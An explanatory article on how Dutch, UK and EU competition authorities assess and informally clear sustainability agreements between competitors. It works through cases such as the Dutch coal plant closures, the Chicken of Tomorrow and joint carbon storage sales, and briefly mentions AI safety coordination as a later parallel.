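# Informal clearance of sustainability agreements by European competition authorities, and its use as a model for AI safety agreements

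## Why competitors ask an authority before they agree

Competition law in the European Union and the United Kingdom bans agreements between competitors that restrict competition, with no general exception for a good cause. Companies that jointly promise to cut emissions or drop a pollutant may therefore be breaking the law. Such a promise is a sustainability agreement, meaning an agreement between competitors that pursues a sustainability objective. Authorities differ on how broadly they define such objectives.

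Since 2020 three competition authorities have published rules on when sustainability agreements are lawful and offered opinions on individual plans before companies carry them out. They are the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law alongside national authorities. In September 2026 the same legal problem arose in the AI industry, when companies' wish to coordinate on safety became a dispute about competition law.

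### Why a company wants its rivals to move too

Take four rival makers of laundry detergent that together supply 80% of a country. All of them use an ingredient that pollutes rivers. A cleaner substitute exists, but it adds 20 cents to the cost of a €4 bottle. Each maker sells 10 million bottles a year and earns 50 cents on each, or €5 million. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

If one maker switches alone and holds its price, its profit drops to 30 cents a bottle, or €3 million. If it charges €4.20 instead and loses three bottles in ten to cheaper brands, it earns €3.5 million. The river also benefits less, because the customers who left now buy the polluting version. If all four makers switch and prices rise by about 20 cents, buyers have few cheaper brands to turn to, so each maker might still sell 9.5 million bottles and earn €4.75 million. Each would then lose €250,000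 a year, compared with at least €1.5 million for a maker that switches alone.

This is the first-mover disadvantage. Sustainability initiatives usually raise costs, according to the Fair Trade Advocacy Office (2023). *Antitrust and ESG* (2025), by the Dutch law firm De Brauw, says that efforts to be greener may therefore make less sustainable but cheaper competitors more attractive to customers, which leads to inertia. In a submission to the CMA, the competition lawyer Maurits Dolmans also cited the fear of free riding. Once three detergent makers have switched, the fourth can keep the old ingredient and undercut them. A vague statement of good intentions does not prevent this, so each maker wants the others to commit.

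Dolmans added the condition that consumers are not willing to pay enough extra. If many buyers want cleaner detergent, the first maker to sell it wins customers, so competition produces it without an agreement. The ACM opened its first draft guidelines, *Sustainability agreements* (2020), with the similar thought that consumers often see sustainability as an improvement in quality. Some competition economists go further and object that people who cite the first-mover disadvantage rarely say what causes it.

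A government could instead ban the ingredient by law. The economics consultancy Oxera reports in *When to give the green light to green agreements* that supporters of agreements consider regulation on the necessary scale politically unrealistic. The CMA accepted at least part of their case. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, its 2023 draft guidance said that competitors may need to agree when the first firm to act would be at a disadvantage, or when no single firm has the resources to reach the goal.

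### What the law forbids

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2020) prohibits agreements between businesses that may affect trade between member states and have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". Its examples include fixing prices, sharing out markets and limiting production or technical development. The UK equivalent, the Chapter I prohibition in section 2 of the *Competition Act 1998* (UK Parliament, 1998), has nearly the same wording but concerns trade within the UK. Neither rule requires a signed contract, and the International Chamber of Commerce warns in *Competition law and sustainability agreements* (2025) that oral deals and "gentlemen's agreements" count too.

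A restriction by object is an agreement that is harmful by its very nature. *It's Not Easy Being Green*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the law therefore presumes it to be illegal. Suppose the detergent makers agree to drop the ingredient and also to add 20 cents to every bottle. The second promise is price fixing, even if the first makes the river cleaner, and an authority does not have to show that anyone paid more.

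A restriction by effect is an agreement whose harm an authority must show from its actual or likely effects in the market. If the makers agree only on the ingredient and each sets its own price, an authority would probably look at effects. It would ask how much prices rise, how much choice disappears, and whether brands outside the agreement could supply the customers who object.

Even a careful lawyer could have trouble classifying the detergent deal. In its summary of the *Green agreements guidance*, the CMA lists agreements to phase out unsustainable products among those unlikely to raise concerns, provided they follow the principles in the full guidance. In the same summary, it warns that an agreement likely to raise prices or reduce choice is likely to restrict competition. The detergent deal would fit both descriptions. The makers supply 80% of the market, so they can't use the CMA's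 allowance for agreements that cover less than 10%.

If companies wrongly conclude that their agreement is lawful, the Commission can fine each of them up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the agreement is automatically void. Voidness alone is a serious problem for firms worried about free riding, because if the fourth maker goes back to the cheap ingredient, the other three cannot enforce its promise in court.

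### The four exemption conditions

An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it passes all four tests in Article 101(3). UK law has the same four tests, and the result is called an exemption in both systems.

First, the agreement must bring benefits. Under the treaty, it has to improve the production or distribution of goods, or promote "technical or economic progress". The detergent makers would need evidence that the old ingredient damages rivers and that the substitute damages them less.

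Each restriction must also be indispensable to those benefits. The makers would have to show that they could not get the same result separately, or by less restrictive means such as a shared label for cleaner detergent. A clause fixing the surcharge would fail this test, because makers do not need a common price to change an ingredient. Authorities do reject green agreements on this ground. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017) report that in 2011 the ACM's predecessor, the NMa, welcomed plans for more sustainable shrimp fishing but stated that agreements between competitors were not necessary for it.

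The condition that causes the most trouble is that consumers, meaning the buyers whom the restriction affects, must get a fair share of the benefits. The Brussels lawyers Kloub, Carroll and Daïnesi Signoret (2023), in *Sustainability Agreements in the EU*, call it the most critical of the four for sustainability agreements, and note that the Commission still requires the benefits to compensate those buyers in full. In the example, buyers pay 20 cents more for each of 38 million bottles, or €7.6 million a year. Suppose cleaner rivers are worth €20 million a year to the whole country, but only €5 million of that goes to buyers of these four brands. The agreement then fails if only the buyers' €5 million counts, but passes easily if the full €20 million does. The three authorities differ on how much of the other €15 million may be counted.

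Finally, the agreement must leave real competition in place. The detergent makers would probably meet this condition, because they would still compete on price, scent and cleaning power, with each other and with the brands that hold the remaining fifth of the market.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) requires whoever alleges an infringement to prove that the agreement restricts competition. The companies must then prove that it meets the four conditions. Even a restriction by object can in principle meet them, but Kloub and colleagues think that highly unlikely in practice, so the classification matters a great deal to companies planning a green agreement.

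### Self-assessment since 2004

Until 2004 the detergent makers could have notified their agreement to the Commission and asked for an individual exemption, which only the Commission could grant. The Council of the European Union ended that system because notifications imposed considerable costs on businesses and kept the Commission from concentrating on the most serious infringements. According to Mondaq's *Regulation 1/2003*, supporters of the change also complained that dominant firms filed too many notifications in the hope of immunity from fines. Since 1 May 2004 an agreement has been lawful or illegal from the start, depending on whether it meets the four conditions, with no prior decision needed. Companies have to judge this for themselves, which is known as self-assessment. The Commission maintains that they are generally well placed to do so, since they know the facts and have case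 law and guidelines to work from. That seems fair for a routine contract, but less so for an agreement whose legality depends on the money value of a clean river. Two ways of getting an answer survived the reform but were almost never used. The Commission kept a power to declare an agreement lawful, which it had apparently never exercised by 2022, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance on questions of competition* (2022). It also offered informal letters on novel questions but issued none until 2020, when it wrote two about health care in the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody's *A Turning Point for Sustainability Cooperation under Competition Law* (2025). In Britain the CMA found that businesses wanted more clarity about what they could legally do together. But a Brussels lawyer's column in PYMNTS (2023)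 reported that some companies publicly blamed the EU's new guidelines for discouraging them from any such cooperation with competitors.

### What informal guidance is

Informal guidance is an authority's non-binding opinion on a specific planned agreement, given at the parties' request. It is easy to confuse with three other instruments.

| Instrument | What it covers | Who sets it in motion | Does it bind national courts? |
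|---|---|---|---|
| Published guidelines | Types of agreement, in general terms | The authority | No |
| Informal guidance | One planned agreement, on the facts the parties supply | The parties | No |
| Formal decision that Article 101 does not apply | One agreement | The Commission, on its own initiative | Yes |
| Statutory exemption | A category of agreements that legislation describes | The legislature | Yes |

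The detergent makers can read guidelines and still not know whether their evidence about rivers is good enough. They have no right to request a formal decision, and under the 2003 regulation the most favourable formal decision a national authority such as the ACM can make is that it sees no grounds for action. A statutory exemption would need a new law. Farming already has such an exemption. De Brauw describes an EU rule that lets agricultural producers make agreements that raise prices or cut quantities if the restriction is indispensable to a sustainability standard higher than the law requires.

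That leaves the informal route, which the authorities run on different terms. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022) limits its opinions, called guidance letters, to questions that existing law does not settle. It excludes hypothetical questions and reserves the Commission's right to refuse. Companies may ask about a plan they have not yet put into practice, but the planning must be well advanced. The CMA has what it calls an open-door policy, under which trade associations and non-governmental organisations may ask as well as businesses. It was still advertising the service in *Working with other businesses on environmental sustainability initiatives* (2026).

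Applicants mostly want an opinion to tell them how the authority reads the law and to give them some assurance about fines. The Commission, for instance, commits in principle not to fine applicants for what they did while relying on its letter in good faith.

### Who can still act against the agreement

A favourable opinion comes from one authority, and four kinds of party can act against an agreement.

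The authority that gave the opinion can return to the case, for example if the detergent makers understated the price rise or the market has changed.

Other authorities can act too. Every national competition authority in the EU can apply Article 101, but loses that power over a case if the Commission opens its own proceedings. Outside the EU, the detergent makers would face separate laws in each country where the agreement has effects. Government support does not rule out an investigation either. De Brauw cites the Soy Moratorium, under which traders agreed not to buy soy from parts of the Amazon deforested after 2008. Several Brazilian government agencies and ministries had signed it, but Brazil's competition authority opened a cartel investigation in August 2025 and suspended the moratorium while it investigates.

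Courts apply the same rules independently of the authorities. In a lawsuit between two of the makers, a judge could declare the detergent agreement void, and an authority's informal opinion would not bind that judge.

Private claimants are people and companies that say the agreement harmed them. A supermarket chain or hospital laundry that paid 20 cents more per bottle could sue the makers for damages.

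### Main steps, 2013 to 2026

- 2013: the ACM objects to a joint plan to close Dutch coal plants.
- 2014: the Dutch economics ministry issues a policy rule on sustainability and the exemption conditions.
- 2015: the ACM objects to a supermarket agreement on better-kept chickens.
- July 2020: the ACM publishes its first draft guidelines on sustainability agreements.
- 2021: the Commission fines BMW and Volkswagen over an agreement on emissions cleaning.
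- October 2022: the Commission relaunches its guidance letters.
- July 2023: the Commission publishes guidelines with a chapter on sustainability agreements.
- 4 October 2023: the ACM adopts its policy rule.
- 12 October 2023: the CMA publishes its Green Agreements Guidance.
- Late 2023: the CMA gives its first informal guidance, to the Fairtrade Foundation.
- 2025: the Commission issues its first letters under the 2022 notice, to port operators and car makers.
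- September 2026: coordination between AI companies on safety becomes a competition law dispute.

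## Two Dutch agreements that failed: closing coal plants and selling better-kept chickens

In 2013 the ACM objected to a plan by power companies to close five old coal plants together. In January 2015 it objected to a plan by supermarkets and poultry producers to sell only chickens that had lived slightly better lives. Both times it estimated the benefits to buyers in money and found them well below the extra cost. The economics ministry named both cases among its reasons for rewriting its policy rule in 2016 (Staatscourant, *Beleidsregel mededinging en duurzaamheid 2016*, 2016), and the ACM later changed its approach too.

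### The coal plants

The closures were part of the Energieakkoord, a national energy accord that employers, unions, environmental groups and the government signed in September 2013. Five plants from the 1980s that made up about 10% of Dutch generating capacity would close early, three in January 2016 and two in July 2017. The signatories had made the closures conditional on a check by the ACM, which the industry association Energie-Nederland requested.

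Power stations generally run in order of cost, cheapest first, so closing five coal plants means that more expensive stations have to run more often. For the ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* (2013), the Dutch energy research institute ECN estimated that the closures would raise wholesale prices by an average of 0.9% between 2016 and 2021, costing Dutch electricity users €75 million a year. ECN expected the plants to close for commercial reasons from 2022 anyway, so it counted no avoided emissions after 2021.

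To value the cleaner air, the ACM used shadow prices, which are amounts that economists assign to a kilogram of pollution because no market sets one. The sum looks like this:

| Pollutant | Avoided per year | Value per kg | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
| Fine dust | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | €4.4 million |
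| Carbon dioxide | 4,700 million kg | €0 | €0 |
| Total | | | €29.3 million |

The ACM rounded the total to €30 million, which left electricity users €45 million a year worse off.

The zero for carbon dioxide comes from the EU's emissions trading system, which caps total emissions from power stations and heavy industry. Companies need an allowance for every tonne they emit. If the Dutch plants closed, their owners would need fewer allowances, and other companies could buy the spare ones and emit the same amount elsewhere. Economists call this the waterbed effect.

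Nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide were also capped, but nationally. Closing the plants would have spared the Netherlands other clean-up measures needed to stay under its caps, and the ACM counted the money saved. With carbon dioxide, the equivalent saving would have gone to companies across the EU, and the ACM gave almost no weight to the small part that would reach Dutch electricity users.

The result depends on this assumption. Valuing the 4.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at about €10 a tonne would have closed the €45 million gap. But the ACM would also have had to count benefits to people outside the Netherlands, which it was not willing to do.

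Energie-Nederland also wanted the benefits of offshore wind farms included, arguing that its members would invest in them only if the closures went ahead. The ACM saw no direct causal link. The association's consultants added that higher electricity prices would save the state €18 million a year in subsidies for renewables, but that would not have closed the gap either. Finally, Energie-Nederland suggested that a lower allowance price might lead the EU to issue fewer allowances later, which the ACM considered too uncertain. The companies had to prove that the agreement met the exemption conditions, so the ACM did not resolve doubts about the forecasts in their favour.

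Critics said the ACM should have judged the accord as a whole and had greatly understated the benefits. In *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*, ACM board member Henk Don replied that the ACM had assessed whether the people who paid more for electricity got enough back. It had not carried out a social cost-benefit analysis and had no opinion on whether the closures were desirable. Don wanted to prevent "producers from being able to decide what constitutes a public interest" and then charging their customers for it. Weighing losses to buyers against gains to others was a political decision, which the government could make by law.

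### How the coal plants closed anyway

The government then had a committee look at nine alternatives, including withdrawing carbon dioxide allowances from the market so that the cut in emissions would be real. According to the economics minister's letter *Duurzame ontwikkeling en beleid* (2014), the agreement would have failed the indispensability condition even with a better balance of costs and benefits, because the government had other ways to get the same result. The minister therefore dropped the agreement and announced a legal minimum efficiency for coal plants of 38% from January 2016 and 40% from July 2017, the same two dates as in the companies' plan.

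All five plants closed in 2016 and 2017. Noviello and Tey (2021) re-examined the ACM's calculation in a master's thesis, *Green Agreement in the Electricity Market*. They compared daily wholesale prices before and after the closures, controlling for fuel prices, allowance prices and the weather, and found prices slightly lower afterwards. They had no comparison group, so this is weak evidence about the closures' effect on prices, but it does not support the forecast of a rise.

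Their second finding is more serious for the ACM. By 2018 the Dutch government had changed its method of valuing pollution, and a new handbook valued nitrogen oxides at €34.70 per kilogram. At the new prices, the cleaner air was worth between €75 million and €165 million a year, with a central estimate of €135 million. Even the lowest estimate equals the €75 million cost, with carbon dioxide reductions still valued at zero. The EU also changed its emissions trading rules in 2018 so that surplus allowances could be cancelled, which weakens the waterbed effect. Noviello and Tey conclude that the ACM was probably wrong to oppose the agreement. That seems a little harsh, since the ACM used the standard prices of 2013, but a result that reverses within five years is a poor basis for firmly opposing an agreement.

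### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In February 2013 Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors agreed on a new minimum standard called the Chicken of Tomorrow. By 2020 it would replace regular chicken in supermarkets, which sold about 95% of the chicken Dutch consumers bought. The birds would be of a slower-growing breed, live 45 days instead of 40, and be kept 19 to a square metre instead of 21. They would also get straw or grain to peck at and six hours of unbroken darkness a day. Farmers promised to use fewer antibiotics, put certified soy in the feed, and emit less ammonia and dust. The supermarkets made no agreement on prices.

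Companies normally have to judge such a plan themselves, but the ACM chose this one as a worked example. It found that the plan would restrict competition because shoppers would no longer be able to buy regular chicken in the participating supermarkets. It then compared costs and benefits per kilogram of fillet.

*Economische effecten van 'Kip van Morgen'* (Mulder, Zomer and colleagues, 2014) sets out the calculation. LEI, an agricultural research institute, had estimated the extra cost at 22.2 cents per kilogram of live chicken, with 18.2 cents arising on the farm and 4 cents in transport and slaughter. Only 16% of a live chicken is fillet. If the whole cost is recovered from fillet sales, it comes to 22.2 ÷ 0.16 cents, or about €1.39 per kilogram of fillet. LEI also divided by 0.95, the supermarkets' share of the fillet market, which gives €1.46.

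### What shoppers would pay

The main benefit, a better life for the chickens, has no market price. The researchers therefore measured willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for an improvement. They gave 1,603 people 15 choices each between two imaginary packs of chicken, with the option of buying neither, because people tend to give unrealistic answers when asked directly what they would pay. The packs differed in price and in six other features, such as how long the bird had lived and whether it could go outside.

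The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each feature, and each extra euro in price, changed the chance that someone would pick a pack. Dividing a feature's estimated weight by the weight of one euro gives the feature's value in euros. Outdoor access had a weight of 0.625 and a euro had a weight of 0.284, so outdoor access was worth 0.625 ÷ 0.284, or €2.20 per 500 grams.

Only two features of the Chicken of Tomorrow counted. Five extra days of life at 2.3 cents a day come to 11.5 cents, and two fewer birds per square metre at 11.2 cents each come to 22.4 cents, for a total of about 34 cents per 500 grams, or 68 cents per kilogram. Lower emissions of ammonia and dust added 14 cents. The promise on antibiotics added nothing, because farmers had already cut their use below the target. Total benefits were 82 cents per kilogram, against a cost of €1.46.

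The researchers also measured the welfare benefit in other ways and got figures between 25 and 92 cents per kilogram, but the agreement failed with all of them.

### What decides the chicken result

The cost figure is easier to challenge than the survey. Peter van Horne of LEI, who produced it, objected in Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen* that €1.46 was the supermarkets' extra cost and that they might not pass all of it on to shoppers, as the ACM had assumed they would. If they had passed on less than 56%, the benefits would have exceeded the price rise. That is possible, but supermarkets can usually pass on a cost that affects every large chain at once.

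Van Horne also objected to assigning the whole extra cost to fillet. The €1.46 includes the extra cost of the legs and wings, while the 68 cents covers only what people would pay for better-kept fillet. In 2014 supermarkets sold about 74 kilograms of other fresh chicken for every 100 kilograms of fillet. If shoppers would also pay 68 cents more per kilogram for those cuts, a generous assumption, the benefit rises from 82 cents to about €1.32, which is still less than the €1.46 cost.

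One feature in the survey was who looked after animal welfare. Respondents read that "collective agreements" meant market-wide deals between supermarkets and farmers on how to produce meat, which describes the Chicken of Tomorrow well. They valued such agreements at 14 cents per 500 grams more than government regulation. But Mulder and colleagues scored the new chicken and the regular one the same on this feature, reasoning that the deal changed purchasing conditions and not supervision. Scoring the new chicken as a collective agreement would add 28 cents per kilogram, for a total of €1.10. Neither correction is enough alone, but together they would raise the benefit to about €1.81, enough for the agreement to pass.

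The costs also include certified soy, but the only environmental benefits in the calculation are lower emissions of ammonia and dust. The calculation leaves out any benefit the soy had where it was grown.

### Shoppers and citizens

Many critics rejected the method, arguing that people think of their budget when they shop but may, as citizens, want better treatment for all chickens. In a poll for the environmental group Natuur & Milieu, reported in NL Times' *Survey* (2015), 65% of the Dutch supported the agreement and 15% wanted to keep battery-farm chicken. The competition law professor Anna Gerbrandy, quoted in Pluimveeweb's *Natuur & Milieu*, said that the ACM looked too much at euros and too little at health, animal welfare and the environment.

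The poll does not contradict the ACM's survey, because someone can support more expensive chicken in general and still refuse to pay €1.46 more a kilogram for chickens that live five days longer and have a little more room. But the survey also contains evidence for the critics. Respondents would pay 75 cents more per 500 grams if many other people bought the same chicken. This suggests that some of them saw little point in paying for animal welfare if few others did, which is an argument for acting together. The agreement got no credit for this, because large numbers of people already bought regular chicken.

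The ACM counted benefits only as far as consumers valued them, whether or not those benefits had a market price. It therefore valued reducing chickens' suffering only at what shoppers would pay for it. This follows from the condition that consumers must get a fair share of the benefits, but it is a narrow way to judge a plan about animal welfare.

The ACM's second objection has held up better. It doubted that the agreement was necessary, because supermarkets were already competing on animal welfare with labels such as Beter Leven (Better Life), run by the Dutch animal protection society. Survey respondents valued chicken with one Beter Leven star at €12 per kilogram more than regular chicken, although it cost only about €3 more in the shops. The ACM blamed poor marketing for the one-star chicken's small market share. Another explanation is that people overstate in surveys what they would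 spend, in which case the 68 cents was probably too high as well.

Over half of the €12 premium came from guaranteed stunning before slaughter. The ACM credited the label with this because it assumed that all the label's chickens were stunned with carbon dioxide gas. The poultry processors' association objected in Pluimveeweb's *'ACM had CO-2 verdoving als eis op moeten nemen'* that the label did not strictly require this method. Without the amount for stunning, the premium is still about €5.65.

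### Chicken in Dutch supermarkets since 2015

The supermarkets shelved the joint plan, but by 2018 they had replaced nearly all their fresh chicken with slower-growing breeds, mostly during 2016 and 2017. The ACM's *Welzijn kip van nu en 'Kip van Morgen'* (2020) covered chains with 97% of the market. The chains' own standard chickens were kept at 13.5 to 17 per square metre, compared with 19 in the agreement. Chicken with a Beter Leven or organic label grew from 11% of sales in 2014 to 21% in 2018. In 2019, buyers of one-star fillet were paying €2.36 more per kilogram. The ACM had expected them to reject an increase of €1.46, though for a smaller improvement.

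In the ACM press release *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*, chairman Martijn Snoep said that businesses had been "perfectly able to switch of their own accord". The study, however, could not determine whether chicken welfare would have improved faster with the agreement, or whether the chains had kept to the spirit of it despite the ACM's opinion. All the chains switched within about two years, which is consistent with competition between them but also with their still following a shared plan.

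For some time, the improvement was also limited to chicken sold in supermarkets. In 2020, about 65 to 70% of Dutch broilers were still fast-growing breeds, raised for export and catering. Slower-growing breeds have more recently reached 55 to 60% of all broilers in the country, according to Faunalytics' *The Unintended Consequences Of Slow-Growing Chickens*.

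## The Dutch authority's policy rule and the agreements it has cleared

In July 2020, five years after it objected to the Chicken of Tomorrow, the ACM published draft guidelines that proposed a more generous reading of the law for agreements that protect the environment. It published a second version in January 2021. The European Commission did not adopt this reading, and in October 2023 the ACM replaced the drafts with a Policy Rule. In it, the ACM follows the Commission's reading of the law but keeps part of its original proposal as a promise about enforcement. Since 2022 the ACM has also published at least 15 opinions on individual plans, most of them for agreements that hardly restrict competition.

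### Counting the benefits to society

*ACM Guidelines on competition law and sustainability* (Raedts, van den Berg and Pliego Selie, 2020), written by three lawyers at Freshfields, described the first draft as a new dawn for sustainability agreements. The second draft, the ACM's *Guidelines Sustainability agreements*, gave special treatment to what it called environmental-damage agreements. These reduce environmental harm from production or consumption, such as greenhouse gases, air pollution or wasted raw materials. Economists call such harm a negative externality because it falls on society and is not reflected in the product's price.

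The ACM proposed to count the benefits to Dutch society as a whole, instead of applying the normal test of full compensation for buyers. It argued that buyers' demand causes the pollution, so it can be fair to compensate them only in part, and that they enjoy the cleaner environment as much as everyone else. The agreement also had to be an efficient way to help meet a national or international standard that did not already bind the companies, or a concrete policy goal such as a percentage cut in Dutch emissions by a certain year.

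In one of the draft's hypothetical examples, five producers of a semi-finished product agree to make their manufacturing carbon-neutral within five years, which raises their prices by 7%. Buyers of the end product make up 30% of the Dutch population. If everyone benefits equally from lower emissions, those buyers receive 30% of the benefits, so the total benefits would have to be at least 3.3 times the extra cost to pass the normal test, but would only have had to match it under the draft. The producers are outside the EU's emissions trading system, which avoids the problem that reduced the value of the coal plants' carbon savings to zero.

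Buyers get only €5 million of the detergent agreement's €20 million in benefits. The agreement would still have passed the draft's test if the government had a target for cleaner rivers and dropping the ingredient was an efficient way to help reach it.

The ACM did not treat animal welfare this way. In another example, five slaughterhouses with 80% of Dutch pork sales agree on better living conditions for pigs. The price of pork rises by 10% at first and is still just under 5% higher after ten years, but consumers are willing to pay only 3% more for the improvement, so the agreement fails. The Chicken of Tomorrow would have failed for the same reason. The ACM reasoned that an agreement on animal welfare does not correct a negative externality or the inefficient use of shared resources. That is debatable, because the way pigs live can also trouble people who never buy pork, and the price of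 pork doesn't reflect that either.

Oddly, the draft also applied the normal test to companies that agreed on a standard stricter than the government's own goal, so they had to compensate buyers in full.

### What replaced the drafts

The Commission was revising its own guidelines on agreements between competitors at the time. Wolters Kluwer's *Sustainability and Competition* describes the ACM's drafts as mostly an attempt, only partly successful, to steer the Commission in a greener direction. The Commission added a chapter on sustainability but kept the requirement of full compensation.

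The ACM followed the Commission because many such agreements can affect trade within the EU, as its chairman Snoep explained in the ACM's *Businesses can collaborate in order to achieve sustainability goals*. The law firm Macfarlanes wrote more bluntly, in the headline of *Going Dutch on sustainability*, that the ACM adopted the new rule "to avoid falling foul of" the Commission's guidance.

The Policy Rule of 4 October 2023 is less than half as long as the drafts. It defines sustainability as society's ability to use the resources available today without jeopardising future generations' ability to meet their own needs. This covers economic, ecological and social development, including labour rights and human rights. The ACM judges agreements with a sustainability objective by the Commission's guidelines, but in two situations it goes further and promises not to take enforcement action.

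One type of agreement covered by the policy rule is an agreement to comply with a binding sustainability rule that the authorities have not fully implemented or do not fully enforce. The Commission already accepts agreements whose only purpose is to comply with sufficiently precise requirements in binding international treaties. The ACM takes a similar approach to agreements to comply with national and European law.

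The other concerns environmental-damage agreements that do not compensate buyers in full. As Wolters Kluwer sets out the conditions, a first look by the ACM must make all of the following plausible:

- The agreement is necessary for the environmental benefits.
- Those benefits sufficiently outweigh the possible harm to competition.
- Consumers in the market concerned receive an appreciable and objective part of the benefits.
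- Enough competition remains.

If so, the ACM does not consider it worthwhile to investigate further.

The Policy Rule closely resembles the 2021 draft but has a different legal basis. The ACM explains that it uses guidance documents to interpret the law and policy rules to set out how it will use its own powers, such as the power to fine. In the draft, the ACM claimed that the detergent agreement could be lawful without full compensation. Under the Policy Rule, it can accept the Commission's view that the agreement is illegal and still take no action against the makers, as long as the buyers' €5 million counts as an appreciable part of the €20 million. The ACM put no figure on "appreciable" when it announced the rule. This protects the companies less than a lawful agreement would, because the ACM's restraint does not bind courts or other authorities.

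### Asking for an opinion

Companies still have to assess their plans themselves first. They can try an anonymous online check, and if they remain unsure after consulting a lawyer, they can ask the ACM to look at the plans. The ACM's *Businesses in the metals sector can collaborate* describes this as "a quick and summary look". Applicants do not have to be parties to the agreement. Trade associations have applied on behalf of their members, and so has a secretariat for clothing companies run by the Social and Economic Council, a Dutch advisory body.

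Applicants describe the plan and explain why they think it is lawful. The ACM usually meets them and may ask further questions, but it does not investigate independently and assumes that what they submit is correct. It then considers whether the plan pursues a sustainability objective and whether it might appreciably restrict competition. If it might, the ACM can assess whether the plan meets the exemption conditions. It publishes the resulting letter without confidential details, often with an English translation and a short announcement.

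The time it takes to get an answer from the ACM varies widely. The trade association for thrift stores wrote to the ACM on 7 April 2026 and received an answer on 5 June. The clothing sector's secretariat first contacted the ACM in November 2023, supplied its own assessment in March 2024 and received an answer in March 2025.

A favourable letter ends with the ACM's decision not to investigate for the time being. The ACM can still investigate later, for example after a complaint, and may then conclude that the agreement is illegal. In that case it will not impose a fine if the applicants informed it in good faith and cooperate in adjusting the agreement. In its letters of June and July 2026, the ACM adds that this is its own policy choice and does not bind other authorities. Its 2025 letter to the clothing sector did not include this warning. The 2021 draft went further by promising not to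 fine companies that never consulted the ACM, if they published their agreement and followed the guidelines in good faith.

### Joint sales of carbon storage

In June 2022, while the second draft was still in use, the ACM gave Shell and TotalEnergies the opinion with the most at stake for competition. The two companies planned to store carbon dioxide from Dutch industry in their empty gas fields under the North Sea. A new pipeline would carry it there as part of Aramis, a project that would cost several billion euros. According to the ACM's *Shell and TotalEnergies can collaborate in the storage of CO2*, the companies wanted to sell roughly the first 20% of the pipeline's capacity together at a joint price. They would compete for the other 80%.

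Joint price setting by competitors is usually a restriction by object, and the contracts here would also run for 15 years. In its letter, as quoted in Hirst (2022), *Shell-Total CO2 storage plan fleshes out European antitrust debate on sustainability*, the ACM wrote that it could not rule out an appreciable restriction of competition, so it worked through the exemption conditions.

The plan would lower costs, because the companies would not build the same infrastructure twice, and reduce risk in a market that did not yet exist. The ACM accepted that the project needed the joint sale to get started. Customers would benefit, since many had few other ways to cut their emissions, and they could lock in government subsidies. Without a subsidy, it would have been cheaper for them to keep emitting and buy allowances. Competition would also remain for most of the capacity. The plan therefore passed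 under the ordinary test.

The ACM also said the plan would probably have passed even if the customers had been worse off, because on "a rough estimate" the benefits to consumers and society outweighed the harm. Hirst notes that the Commission rejects this reasoning, though it could probably also have approved the plan on the ordinary test. The estimate also fits poorly with the coal case, because these customers are in the same emissions trading system, although the EU's 2018 reform is a good reason to value their carbon savings at more than zero. Still, a rough estimate is weak support for a project of several billion euros, especially when the chicken case had a detailed survey.

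The joint sale went ahead. Aramis (2023) reported that more than 20 potential customers wanted more than the 5 million tonnes a year on offer, so the sellers developed a non-discriminatory procedure for choosing among them. Although the ACM had removed the competition law problem, the project still had a financial one. In 2025, both companies decided not to invest in the pipeline itself, and the Dutch government committed €639 million to keep the project going, according to OE Digital's *Netherlands Commits $726M for Aramis CCS as Shell, TotalEnergies Opt Out*.

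### Enforcing rules that others ignore

Also in 2022, Dutch garden centres agreed to temporarily stop buying from growers who repeatedly used illegal pesticides. Boycotts are normally suspect under competition law because buyers who jointly refuse a supplier can put it out of business. The ACM accepted this one, noting in its *Letter in response to sustainability initiative about reduction of illegal pesticides* that certification labels had failed to solve the problem and that growers who broke the law had lower costs than those who obeyed it. A garden centre that dropped such growers on its own would presumably have lost cheap plants to its rivals.

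The ACM later measured this agreement's effects, which it has rarely done for a plan it cleared. Its *Impact assessment of sustainability initiative in garden retail sector*, published in February 2025, concluded that the cooperation helps growers and garden centres comply with the rules.

The ACM turned this kind of reasoning into a general promise in the Policy Rule, and applied the rule on the day it adopted it. Commercial waste collectors wanted to agree to always offer new business customers a contract with at least two separate waste streams, such as organic and residual waste. Customers who preferred to put everything in one bin would have less choice, but most of them already had a legal duty to separate their waste, so the collectors were only helping them comply. According to Wolters Kluwer, the ACM found that the effect on the limited group of customers without this duty could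 have only a negligible impact on the Dutch market.

### Supply chains in clothing, metal and stone

Three opinions from 2025 concern companies that promise to look for abuses such as forced labour and pollution among their suppliers, many of which are abroad. The most detailed is the ACM's *Informal guidance Alliance on Sustainable Garments, Textile, and Shoes* (2025). Alliance members must publish the locations of their factories, report on their progress, and join a complaints mechanism in the countries where they produce.

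Clothing companies could use such an alliance to boycott suppliers together or to learn each other's costs and plans. The ACM was satisfied that the agreement addressed both risks. Each member decides for itself which suppliers to drop, and can do more than the agreement requires. Confidential information goes to the independent secretariat, which combines the figures and removes names before a steering group sees the results. No individual member sits on that group.

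Publishing factory locations was the harder point. The ACM's 2021 draft included a hypothetical agreement between wood processors with 90% of the Dutch market. The ACM rejected a fixed surcharge on the price of wood. It also rejected a promise to publish their suppliers, because the processors might learn sensitive information about each other. The clothing companies publish only factory locations, without volumes, costs or product types. For niche products that only a few factories can make, a location alone may reveal too much, so a member can ask for an exemption. The ACM gave its approval on the assumption that members will use this option when they need it.

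The ACM also considered arrangements that the alliance had not yet made, including an agreement to pay a living wage. It saw no risk in principle in such an agreement if each company continues to set its own wages and prices and decides for itself how to pass on the cost. The members will have to assess the final text themselves.

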